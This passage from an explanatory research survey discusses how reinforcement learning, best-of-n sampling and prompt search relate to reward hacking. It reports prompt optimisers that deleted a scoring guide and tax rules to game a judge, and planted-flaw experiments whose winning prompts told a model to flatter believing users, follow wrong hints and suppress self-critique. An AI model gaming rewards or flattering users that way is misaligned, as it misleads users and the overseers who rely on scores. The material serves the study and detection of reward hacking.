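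Another test for selection is to measure how much a model can improve without any reward. *Distribution sharpening* makes the model's likely answers more likely by raising the probability of each whole text to a power α and rescaling. In the four-text toy model, α = 2 raises "bad meal" from 0.40 to 0.53 and leaves "good film" at 0.30. Lowering the sampling temperature has a slightly different effect because it sharpens one token at a time. In the toy model it gives "good film" only 0.28, since it reduces the chance of starting with "good" without accounting for how predictable the next word would then be.

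In 2025, Karan and Du proposed a way to sample from the sharpened distribution. Their method, power sampling, repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and tends to keep the changes that make the whole answer more probable. It improved reasoning without further training, which suggested that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning might come from sharpening.

Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, compared the two directly. They used the same reinforcement learning program for both and changed only the reward. One version rewarded right answers, and the other rewarded answers that the starting model considered probable. They also tried power sampling and beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial answers as it writes. These are the percentages of problems solved in a single try:

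| Model and test | Starting model | Beam search | Power sampling (α = 4) | Trained to sharpen, best point | Trained to sharpen, end | Trained on right answers, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Math-500 | 38.2 | 44.8 | 46.3 | 40.9 | 1.9 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Math-500 | 58.3 | 69.2 | 65.8 | 63.5 | 19.6 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Minerva | 23.0 | 24.6 | 30.7 | 25.2 | 10.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 30.0 | 27.6 | 35.4 | 12.0 | 40.9 |
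| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 27.6 | 26.7 | 24.4 | 28.5 | 19.9 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 9.4 | 6.7 | 6.9 | 13.6 | 4.9 | 16.6 |

On the easier tests, sharpening sometimes did as well as rewarding right answers. For Qwen2.5-3B, beam search scored highest on Math-500 and power sampling scored highest on Minerva. On the three competition tests, rewarding right answers did clearly better.

Training the model to maximise probability collapsed because every additional token lowers the probability of a text. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each are about 28 times as likely as 200 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, so a hasty guess can be more probable than a careful solution. Raised to the power α = 4, that ratio grows to about 600,000. When Mittal and colleagues scored all answers over the same fixed length, the collapse largely disappeared, and the final score of Qwen2.5-3B on Math-500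 rose from 19.6% to 60.0%. They conclude that beam search and power sampling help partly because these methods don't optimise probability very well.

The comparison is probably unfair to power sampling. With α = 1, power sampling should draw from the same distribution as ordinary sampling from the starting model, but it scored 47.7% on Math-500 with Qwen2.5-3B, while ordinary sampling scored 58.3%. Something in the program or its settings must have lowered the scores, so Karan and Du's own implementation might do better.

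The pass@16 results are more revealing about new abilities. On Math-500, rewarding right answers raised the single-try score of Qwen2.5-3B by 8.6 points but its pass@16 only from 87.5% to 87.9%, so it mostly became more reliable on problems it could already solve. The pass@16 of Qwen3-4B rose more, from 45.6% to 66.7% on AIME 2024 and by 11 to 12 points on the other two competitions. Most of this increase can't be evidence of skills learned from the reward, because the model trained only to sharpen achieved much of it without any information about which answers were right. At its best point, that model reached 60.0% on AIME 2024 and slightly beat the reward-trained model on AIME 2025, with 53.3% against 52.2%. Some of the increase may come from shorter answers, if the tests cut off long ones. Each competition also has only 30 problems.

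Mittal and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with a KL penalty towards the starting model, and the results bear on the conditioning hypothesis. With β = 0.01, the model solved 36.9% of the AIME 2024 problems in a single try, and with β = 0.0001 it solved 45.3%. If a right answer earns a reward of one, the optimum for β = 0.01 multiplies the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. A model that had become the starting model conditioned on being right would therefore have solved nearly every problem it had any practical chance of solving. The trained network solved far fewer, so we can learn little about what it had become from the formula for the optimum.

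All three starting models had already been through post-training, and the runs lasted at most 1,000 steps. The experiments therefore show the effect of a little extra training on small assistants, and longer training of larger models could give different results. The question is also still in dispute, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities if it presents problems in a suitable order.

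### Prompts that change what training teaches

A model can learn different things from the same outputs, depending on the prompts that accompany them in training. This should not happen if training only selected outputs. *Inoculation prompting*, which Tan and colleagues and Wichers and colleagues described in 2025, relies on this effect. Suppose the training answers are in French, which the developer wants, and playful, which the developer doesn't want. If the prompt asks for a playful answer during training, then once the developer removes that prompt, the model is less playful than it would have been after training without it.

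One explanation is that the prompt already makes playfulness more likely, so the weights don't have to change as much to fit the data. Suppose, with invented figures on the log-odds scale, that the model starts at −3 for playfulness (a 5% chance) and fitting the data requires 4 (98%). Without a prompt, training has to add 7. If the prompt adds 5, training has to add only 2, which leaves the model at −1 (27%) when the prompt is removed. Betley and colleagues' result with insecure code fits this pattern, since an innocent explanation in the training prompts prevented the wider misbehaviour.

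Part of the effect may arise because a model trained with one fixed prompt learns to show *everything* it has learned mainly when that prompt is present. Removing the prompt then weakens the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Researchers tested this by repeating and extending seven experiments from the two 2025 papers, using supervised fine-tuning on fairly small models. In five of the seven, even an irrelevant prompt, such as a fact about Venus, suppressed some of what the model had learned. In six, the inoculation prompt also weakened the wanted trait. When the researchers used thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt, so that no single text could act as a trigger, much of the wanted trait usually came back, but in most cases so did some of the unwanted trait.

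In the experiment with Spanish answers in capital letters, irrelevant prompts made the traits generalise better instead. In other experiments, the inoculation prompt asked for exactly the behaviour in the training data, which left the model almost nothing to learn. A lack of change in those experiments therefore isn't evidence of selective learning. The researchers ran each condition only once. They conclude that inoculation is real but that ordinary dependence on context explains part of it, though they couldn't say how much.

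Rewards are ambiguous because a model can learn different things from the same reinforced outputs. A developer can influence what it learns by changing the prompt under which it produces those outputs, but what it learns may then apply only to prompts like the ones used in training.

Lindsey (2026) reports the same difficulty with Anthropic's own models, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. On the persona selection account, a trained character should show its traits in every setting, and the hostility in the insecure-code experiment did spread to other subjects. Lindsey is summarising experience and gives no figures, but the remark suggests that developers can't count on good traits to spread in the same way. They would have to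 test a trained character in each kind of setting where people will use it.

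## Does prompt search exploit flawed rewards as reinforcement learning does?

Developers rarely have a program that measures exactly what they want, so they use a proxy reward, such as a model's estimate of how people would rate an answer. A good proxy agrees with real quality on most of the outputs a model ordinarily produces. But an optimiser searches for the highest-scoring outputs, and some of these score well only because the proxy is wrong about them. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the real result gets no better or gets worse.

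### How a score separates from its aim

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the best-known measurements of how optimisation exploits a flawed reward in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement to compare a proxy reward model's score with a known standard. As they optimised harder against the proxy, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. This happened with both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which changes no weights. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still treats this rise and fall as the main problem with choosing among many outputs.

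*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A model has five possible outputs, and the proxy gives the two rarest scores that are far too high.

| Output | Probability | Real quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 |

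Drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest proxy score gives these averages:

| n | Proxy score | Real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With eight draws, the selection mostly replaces the worthless output a with the good output c. With a thousand, it nearly always finds e.

The curve can have other shapes. If the proxy instead scores output a at 0.90 and rates the rest about correctly, real quality falls from 0.31 to below 0.01 with eight draws. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possibilities: quality can improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. A developer who doesn't know where the proxy is wrong can't predict which of these will happen.

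Wahi also models prompt search, as an optimiser that can shift the probabilities in only one way and by a limited amount. The final quality is 0.60 with the first proxy, because the optimiser can't put nearly all the probability on e, and 0.04 with the second. These limits therefore protect against flaws in how a proxy scores rare outputs, but not in how it scores common ones. Real prompts may behave quite differently from this optimiser, and Wahi concludes that no method of optimisation is always the safest.

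A limit on how far the outputs move does give some protection. If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, then moving the output distribution by a given KL divergence changes the average error by at most

M √(KL / 2)

With M = 1 and a divergence of 0.02, the score can become at most 0.1 more misleading than it was at the start. Limiting a prompt's length or the number of edits to it doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't limit how much the outputs change.

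### The argument over filtering

In December 2022, Buck Shlegeris's post *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"* prompted a debate among researchers about whether reinforcement learning is especially prone to exploiting flawed rewards. He wrote that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) seemed no worse than choosing prompts carefully, or than generating 100 outputs and having another model pick the best. He thought RLHF was probably safer than prompting, because it gets more out of a model, so developers could reach a given level of performance with a less capable one.

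A commenter who writes as davidad replied with an argument in four steps:

1. Human feedback is systematically wrong. For example, raters prefer an impressive confabulation to "I don't know".
2. In text that people write, the features raters go by, such as looking well reasoned, correlate with the features they care about, such as being coherent. A model trained to predict that text preserves some of this correlation.
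3. Reinforcement learning puts pressure on the model to break the correlation in favour of whatever earns approval.
4. Filtering finished outputs preserves the correlation, so the outputs that pass are more likely to have the qualities the raters thought they were selecting.

Another commenter, Erik Jenner, described a case that shows how this could happen. Suppose the score X and the real value Y each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.5. If we draw 1,000 pairs and keep the one with the highest X, its X will average about 3.2 and its Y about 1.6. Training could instead raise the mean of X to 3.2 and leave the mean of Y at 0, which gives the same score with no gain in value. Jenner didn't know which kind of change reinforcement learning makes.

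Shlegeris accepted the first two steps but doubted the others. Korbak and colleagues had shown that, with a KL penalty, the optimum is the original distribution reweighted towards the answers that raters like. Shlegeris saw no general reason why this reweighting should break correlations more than best-of-n sampling does. Saying which method does worse at a given level of reward would require further assumptions about how the score and the real value vary together.

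Lawrence Chan pointed out that reinforcement learning and filtering are rarely compared at equal strength. Reinforcement learning regularly finds texts so improbable under the original model that filtering would need about 10¹³ samples to find one. Nobody filters that many samples, and Chan saw no reason to think it would be safe. Rohin Shah expected filtering to be worse in one way, because it can reach a high score only by selecting increasingly extreme outputs, while training can change how the model produces them.

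Shlegeris also cited Gao and colleagues' experiments, in which the gold score depended on the proxy score in a similar way for both methods. Chan added that, at the same proxy score, reinforcement learning had moved the model further from where it started. Davidad was not persuaded, because the gold model represents the approval a person gives with a click. He was worried about the difference between that approval and what a whole research group would conclude after unlimited time to study the answer, and no experiment of this kind measures that difference.

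### Three modules

Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, constructed a case in which davidad is right. A model's output combines three modules. Module A tries to be both true and persuasive, B tries only to be true, and C tries only to be persuasive. They produce the numbers a, b and c, and the model gives them weights α, β and γ, which can't be negative and add up to one. The output then has

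truth T = αa + βb

persuasiveness P = αa + γc

The raters can measure only persuasiveness. Suppose the three weights are equal, each module's number comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the means are 1 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. On average, the output has a truth of 2/3 and a persuasiveness of 1. Because T and P both contain a, the more persuasive outputs also tend to be truer. Among outputs with persuasiveness p, the expected truth is

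E[T | P = p] = E[T] + k (p − E[P]), where k = 1 / (1 + (γσ_C / ασ_A)²)

Here σ_A and σ_C are the standard deviations of A and C, so k is 1/2. If we filter for a persuasiveness of 2, the expected truth is 2/3 + 1/2, or about 1.17. Filtering makes the outputs both more persuasive and truer, although only about one output in 59 passes the filter.

In this example, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights and leaves the modules unchanged. The average persuasiveness, α + 2γ, is highest when γ is 1 and the other weights are 0. Without any filtering, the trained model's outputs then average 2 for persuasiveness and 0 for truth. If A's mean persuasiveness had been higher than C's, the same training would have put all the weight on A, and the outputs would have been true as well.

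Paul Christiano replied that the model in the example can't produce the distribution that filtering produces. With a KL penalty, he argued, only this sort of limit on the model can cause the difference. A short calculation supports him. If training could change the numbers themselves instead of only the weights, with a KL penalty of strength 2/9, the optimum would raise the means of a and c by 1.5 each, to 2.5 and 3.5. Persuasiveness would then average (2.5 + 3.5)/3 = 2, and truth (2.5 + 1)/3 = 1.17, the same as with filtering.

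Marks had made a similar point and did not rely much on the example as a description of real training. It doesn't explain, for instance, why very heavy filtering also goes wrong. He used it mainly to show that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever *causes* a high score, while filtering also benefits from whatever merely correlates with one. Neither he nor Christiano was comfortable assuming that a model's abilities compete for a fixed total weight, and nobody in the exchange had evidence about how much they do.

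### Which case a prompt resembles

Nobody in that exchange applied the example to prompt search, so what follows is an inference. A prompt can't change what the modules are able to do, but it could change how much each one contributes. This would fit the finding of Petrov and colleagues that prefixes can bring out and combine existing skills but struggle to add new ones. In Marks's model, a prompt would then set α, β and γ:

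| What the prompt asks for | α | β | γ | Persuasiveness | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| An accurate and convincing argument | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Persuasion at any cost | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

A search that scores only persuasiveness would choose the last prompt and end up where reinforcement learning did. If prompts work this way, searching for one is like training the weights and unlike filtering, even though the network never changes. A developer who kept the first prompt and filtered its outputs would still get both persuasiveness and truth. No prompt could match those filtered outputs, because when a prompt's average persuasiveness P is above 1, its average truth is at most 2 − P.

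The inference fails if a prompt works mainly as evidence about where a text comes from. A prompt saying that an argument convinced a panel of experts might then make the model's arguments more truthful as well as more persuasive, because such arguments in the training text were often sound. Real prompts probably work partly this way, but a search guided only by the score can't select for the prompts that keep truth and persuasiveness correlated.

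### Sampling and taking the maximum

Another of Chan's examples shows how conditioning on a high score differs from searching for the highest one. In it, a model can produce a million ordinary sentences, all equally likely, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100. It can also produce one adversarial sentence, just as likely as each of the others, with a mistaken reward of 100,000. If we condition on a reward above 99, about 10,000 ordinary sentences qualify, so the chance of getting the adversarial one is about one in 10,000, whereas choosing the sentence with the highest reward always gives us the adversarial one.

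Best-of-n sampling lies between the two. The chance of picking the adversarial sentence is still about one in 10,000 with 100 draws, but rises to 63% with a million.

A KL penalty works badly in this case. With a penalty of strength 5,000, the optimal policy produces the adversarial sentence 99.8% of the time. Doubling the penalty reduces this to about 2%, but it also leaves almost no preference among the ordinary sentences, whose average reward rises only from 50 to 50.08. Capping every reward at 100 would solve the problem if the developer knew that no honest answer deserves more.

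A prompt search picks the prompt with the highest average reward, but the outputs are still sampled from the distribution that prompt selects. If every prompt on a fixed list produces the adversarial sentence once in a million samples, a search that scores a few thousand outputs will probably never sample it. The danger is greater with GEPA, because its prompt writer reads the transcripts and, if the sentence appears once, can ask for it in the next prompt. A prompt that produced the sentence only 1% of the time would have an average reward of about 1,050, higher than any prompt that doesn't exploit the flaw.

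### Prompt optimisers and real scoring programs

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes what happened when prompt optimisers ran for months on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. In each of these cases, the program improved the score by changing only text:

- **A deleted scoring guide.** One optimiser was revising the instructions of a model that rated code from 1 to 5. It replaced the entire guide with a placeholder. The model's replies no longer contained any ratings, so the software silently recorded a 3 for everything. That happened to be closer to the reference scores than the original ratings were. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program kept the empty prompt until a person noticed.
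- **Imitated vocabulary.** A judge compared a model's explanations with reference explanations and favoured certain stock phrases. The optimiser added an instruction to open every explanation with those phrases. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model became no better at finding defects.
- **Deleted tax rules.** A data error had marked an agreement as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The model had correctly flagged the omission, so the optimiser removed the tax rules from the prompt to bring the model into agreement with the label.

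These observations come from one engineer, and most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases, but they show that prompt search can exploit a flawed score without any change to the weights. They don't show whether it does so more or less than reinforcement learning would. In the other paper, Wahi reports that Liu and colleagues found reinforcement learning better at discovering loopholes than methods that don't change the weights. Wahi warns against treating the widely quoted 25-fold gap, which comes from a single example about social media, as a general figure.

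The tax case also shows a limit of reading prompts. Someone who checked the final version for suspicious instructions would have found none, because the fault was that something was missing. They would have had to compare it with the earlier version to notice.

### Three rewards with known flaws

A direct comparison needs rewards whose flaws researchers have planted themselves. Biddulph and Carroll provide one in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. They built three settings:

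- **Hinted questions.** The model answers multiple-choice questions, half of which contain a hint that points to a wrong answer. The hint may be a black square beside one option, for example, or a piece of code that appears to check the answer. The reward goes to the hinted answer when there is a hint and to the correct one otherwise.
- **Targeted sycophancy.** A simulated user asks whether some delusional idea is true. Notes on earlier conversations show whether this user trusts AI uncritically or checks its advice. With trusting users, the model earns reward for agreeing. With sceptical ones, it earns reward for sensible conduct such as offering a more realistic explanation.
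- **Word chains.** The model links two words through common phrases, as "fast food" links "fast" to "food", and then has to list possible faults in its own answer. A language model grades the chain after reading this self-criticism, so honest criticism tends to lower the score.

Biddulph and Carroll optimised prompts for the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B with GEPA, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 to write them. They also trained the same model by reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty. To measure the damage, they defined a "true" reward for each setting that the exploit doesn't raise. The highest-scoring prompts they found had these results, where both rewards run from 0 to 1 and the last column counts only cases in which the exploit was possible:

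| Setting | Proxy reward | True reward | Exploit used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions, six kinds of hint | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Targeted sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

Prompt search can almost always exploit a flawed reward, but it didn't always get as much reward as reinforcement learning. In targeted sycophancy and word chains, no prompt fully matched the trained model. Reinforcement learning needed about 20 to 160 times as many runs of the model as prompt search.

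For every prompt in the table, the researchers had told the prompt writer to look for exploits. Without that instruction, the writers seemed reluctant to propose any, which Biddulph and Carroll attribute to their safety training. Ordinary searches, which lacked the instruction, still readily found the exploit in the hinted questions, where it is easy to spot. In each of the other two settings, only one ordinary search led to exploitation in more than 60% of cases. Reinforcement learning differs here because gradient descent has no such reluctance. But a developer can't rely on a prompt writer's reluctance, because a different writer might not have had the same training, and the one in Wahi's system found phrases the judge scored highly without being asked to.

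### How openly the prompts state the exploit

The winning prompts are usually blunt. One tells the model to "abandon facts, logic, and ethics" in support of any answer the user seems to prefer. Another divides users into believers and sceptics, then tells the model to validate the believers' ideas with talk of quantum physics.

Biddulph and Carroll measured this openness in cases where a model had used the exploit. They had GPT-5 judge whether GEPA's optimised prompt stated the exploit, and whether the models trained with reinforcement learning stated it in their reasoning before answering. Among models that used the exploit often, the prompts stated it more consistently than the reasoning did in all three settings. The difference was largest for word chains. Among word-chain models that used the exploit in more than 60% of cases, GPT-5 found it in the prompt 93% of the time when the search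 included a request for exploits and 32% of the time when it didn't, compared with 1% of the time in the trained models' reasoning.

The size of the gap depends partly on the judge. For sycophancy, GPT-5 found the exploit in 45% of the reasoning from the models that used it most. The researchers estimate that Claude Opus 5 would have found it in about 75%, though the rate for prompts would still have been higher. Reasoning is harder to classify because a model may note that a user trusts it and then agree with the user, without connecting the two.

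The choice of settings also favours the prompts. Biddulph and Carroll deliberately picked exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning, so the trained model could use them without writing them down. They expect more complicated exploits, such as those in programming, to be about as visible in a model's reasoning as in a prompt.

In each setting, 78 to 87% of the prompts that GPT-5 flagged led to exploitation in at least 40% of cases. Most of the false alarms involved a hint that made it look as if the model had given the wrong answer earlier in the conversation. The optimised prompts told the model to repeat that answer, but the user's message told it not to rely on its previous response, and it often obeyed the user. When the researchers deleted the user's instruction, the average reward for one such prompt rose from 0.69 to 0.87. A prompt's text can therefore show what behaviour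 the search was optimising for even when the model doesn't reliably produce it.

### Removing the exploit

Because the exploit is written in the prompt, people can delete it. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro remove only the lines containing the exploit. In all three settings, the prompted model then used the exploit less often, its true reward rose and its proxy reward fell, which is good evidence that those lines caused the behaviour. A model's written reasoning is harder to test this way, and deleting it would not change the trained weights.

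How well the deletion works depends on knowing what to look for. These are the averages for word chains:

| Prompt | True reward | Exploit used |
|---|---|---|
| As optimised | 0.39 | 47% |
| Edited with a description of this exploit | 0.49 | 25% |
| Edited with a general definition of reward hacking | 0.41 | 43% |

When given only the general definition, Gemini left in lines such as "Do NOT include critique". It didn't have the users' messages, which all asked for criticism, so such lines looked harmless. In the other two settings, the general definition worked about as well as the specific one.

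Editing sometimes leaves very little of a prompt. It reduced one prompt for the hinted questions to a single instruction about the format of the answer. An edited sycophancy prompt told the model to reject every such idea kindly and recommend professional help. This suits the "true" reward, but that reward is also only a stand-in. Biddulph and Carroll say that maximising it would be undesirable in practice, since not every user with an odd idea should be sent to a therapist.

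### Explaining a trained model with a prompt

The same method can help explain what reinforcement learning has taught a model. The researchers showed the prompt writer a trained model's answers and scores, and asked it for instructions that would make the original model behave the same way. This raised the reward of the resulting prompts by 0.18 on word chains, the only setting with a statistically clear improvement. Adding the trained model's reasoning gave no significant improvement in any setting, so the method could also work on a model whose reasoning is missing or unreadable.

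A prompt found this way explains only the behaviour it reproduces. If the trained model gets a reward of 0.9 and the prompted model gets 0.7, the remaining 0.2 could come from harmless skill or a second exploit, and reading the prompt would not reveal which.

A prompt can also omit an exploit because the model already uses it without being told to. In an early version of the word chains, Qwen rarely criticised its own answers whatever the prompt said, so adding an instruction about self-criticism would have made little difference. This seriously limits prompt search as a way to check a reward before training on it, because the exploits a model already tends to use are the easiest for training to reinforce.

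### Would the prompts stay readable under stronger optimisation?

The searches in this study were short, with about 1,000 scored runs each. In every setting, the researchers could cut prompts to less than half their length and keep at least 95% of the reward, and the shorter prompts still stated the exploit. This suggests that the explicit instruction causes much of the reward, rather than just accompanying some less obvious cause.

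But some prompts still caused part of the bad behaviour after their explicit instructions were edited out. Describing the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy answers from the script more often. A list of recommended jargon, including "Quantum" and "Surveillance", led it to support users' delusions. One early word-chain prompt told the model never to use a weak link and always to make the chain three words long, though it often couldn't do both. The model usually broke the first rule without mentioning it. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice such lines. That seems likely for these examples, but less so for prompts like those of Batorski and colleagues, whose readable text about ritual or tone had effects that nobody would guess from the words.

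In these experiments, a prompt's reward never depended on whether a reader would object to it. Adding a penalty for objectionable prompts could make them less open about what they do. Training the prompt writer itself by reinforcement learning could have the same effect, because its wording would then adapt to the reward. Deng and colleagues obtained unreadable prompts from such training, using an objective that did not favour clear language.

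The other change is to reject any prompt that mentions an exploit and let the search continue with the same flawed reward. Prompts that produce the exploit without mentioning it would then be the most likely to survive, and the leftover lines show that such prompts exist. Biddulph and Carroll edited their prompts only after the search had ended, so their results don't show how quickly a continuing search would find them. Correcting the reward as soon as a prompt reveals a flaw avoids favoring such prompts, because the exploit no longer earns a higher reward.
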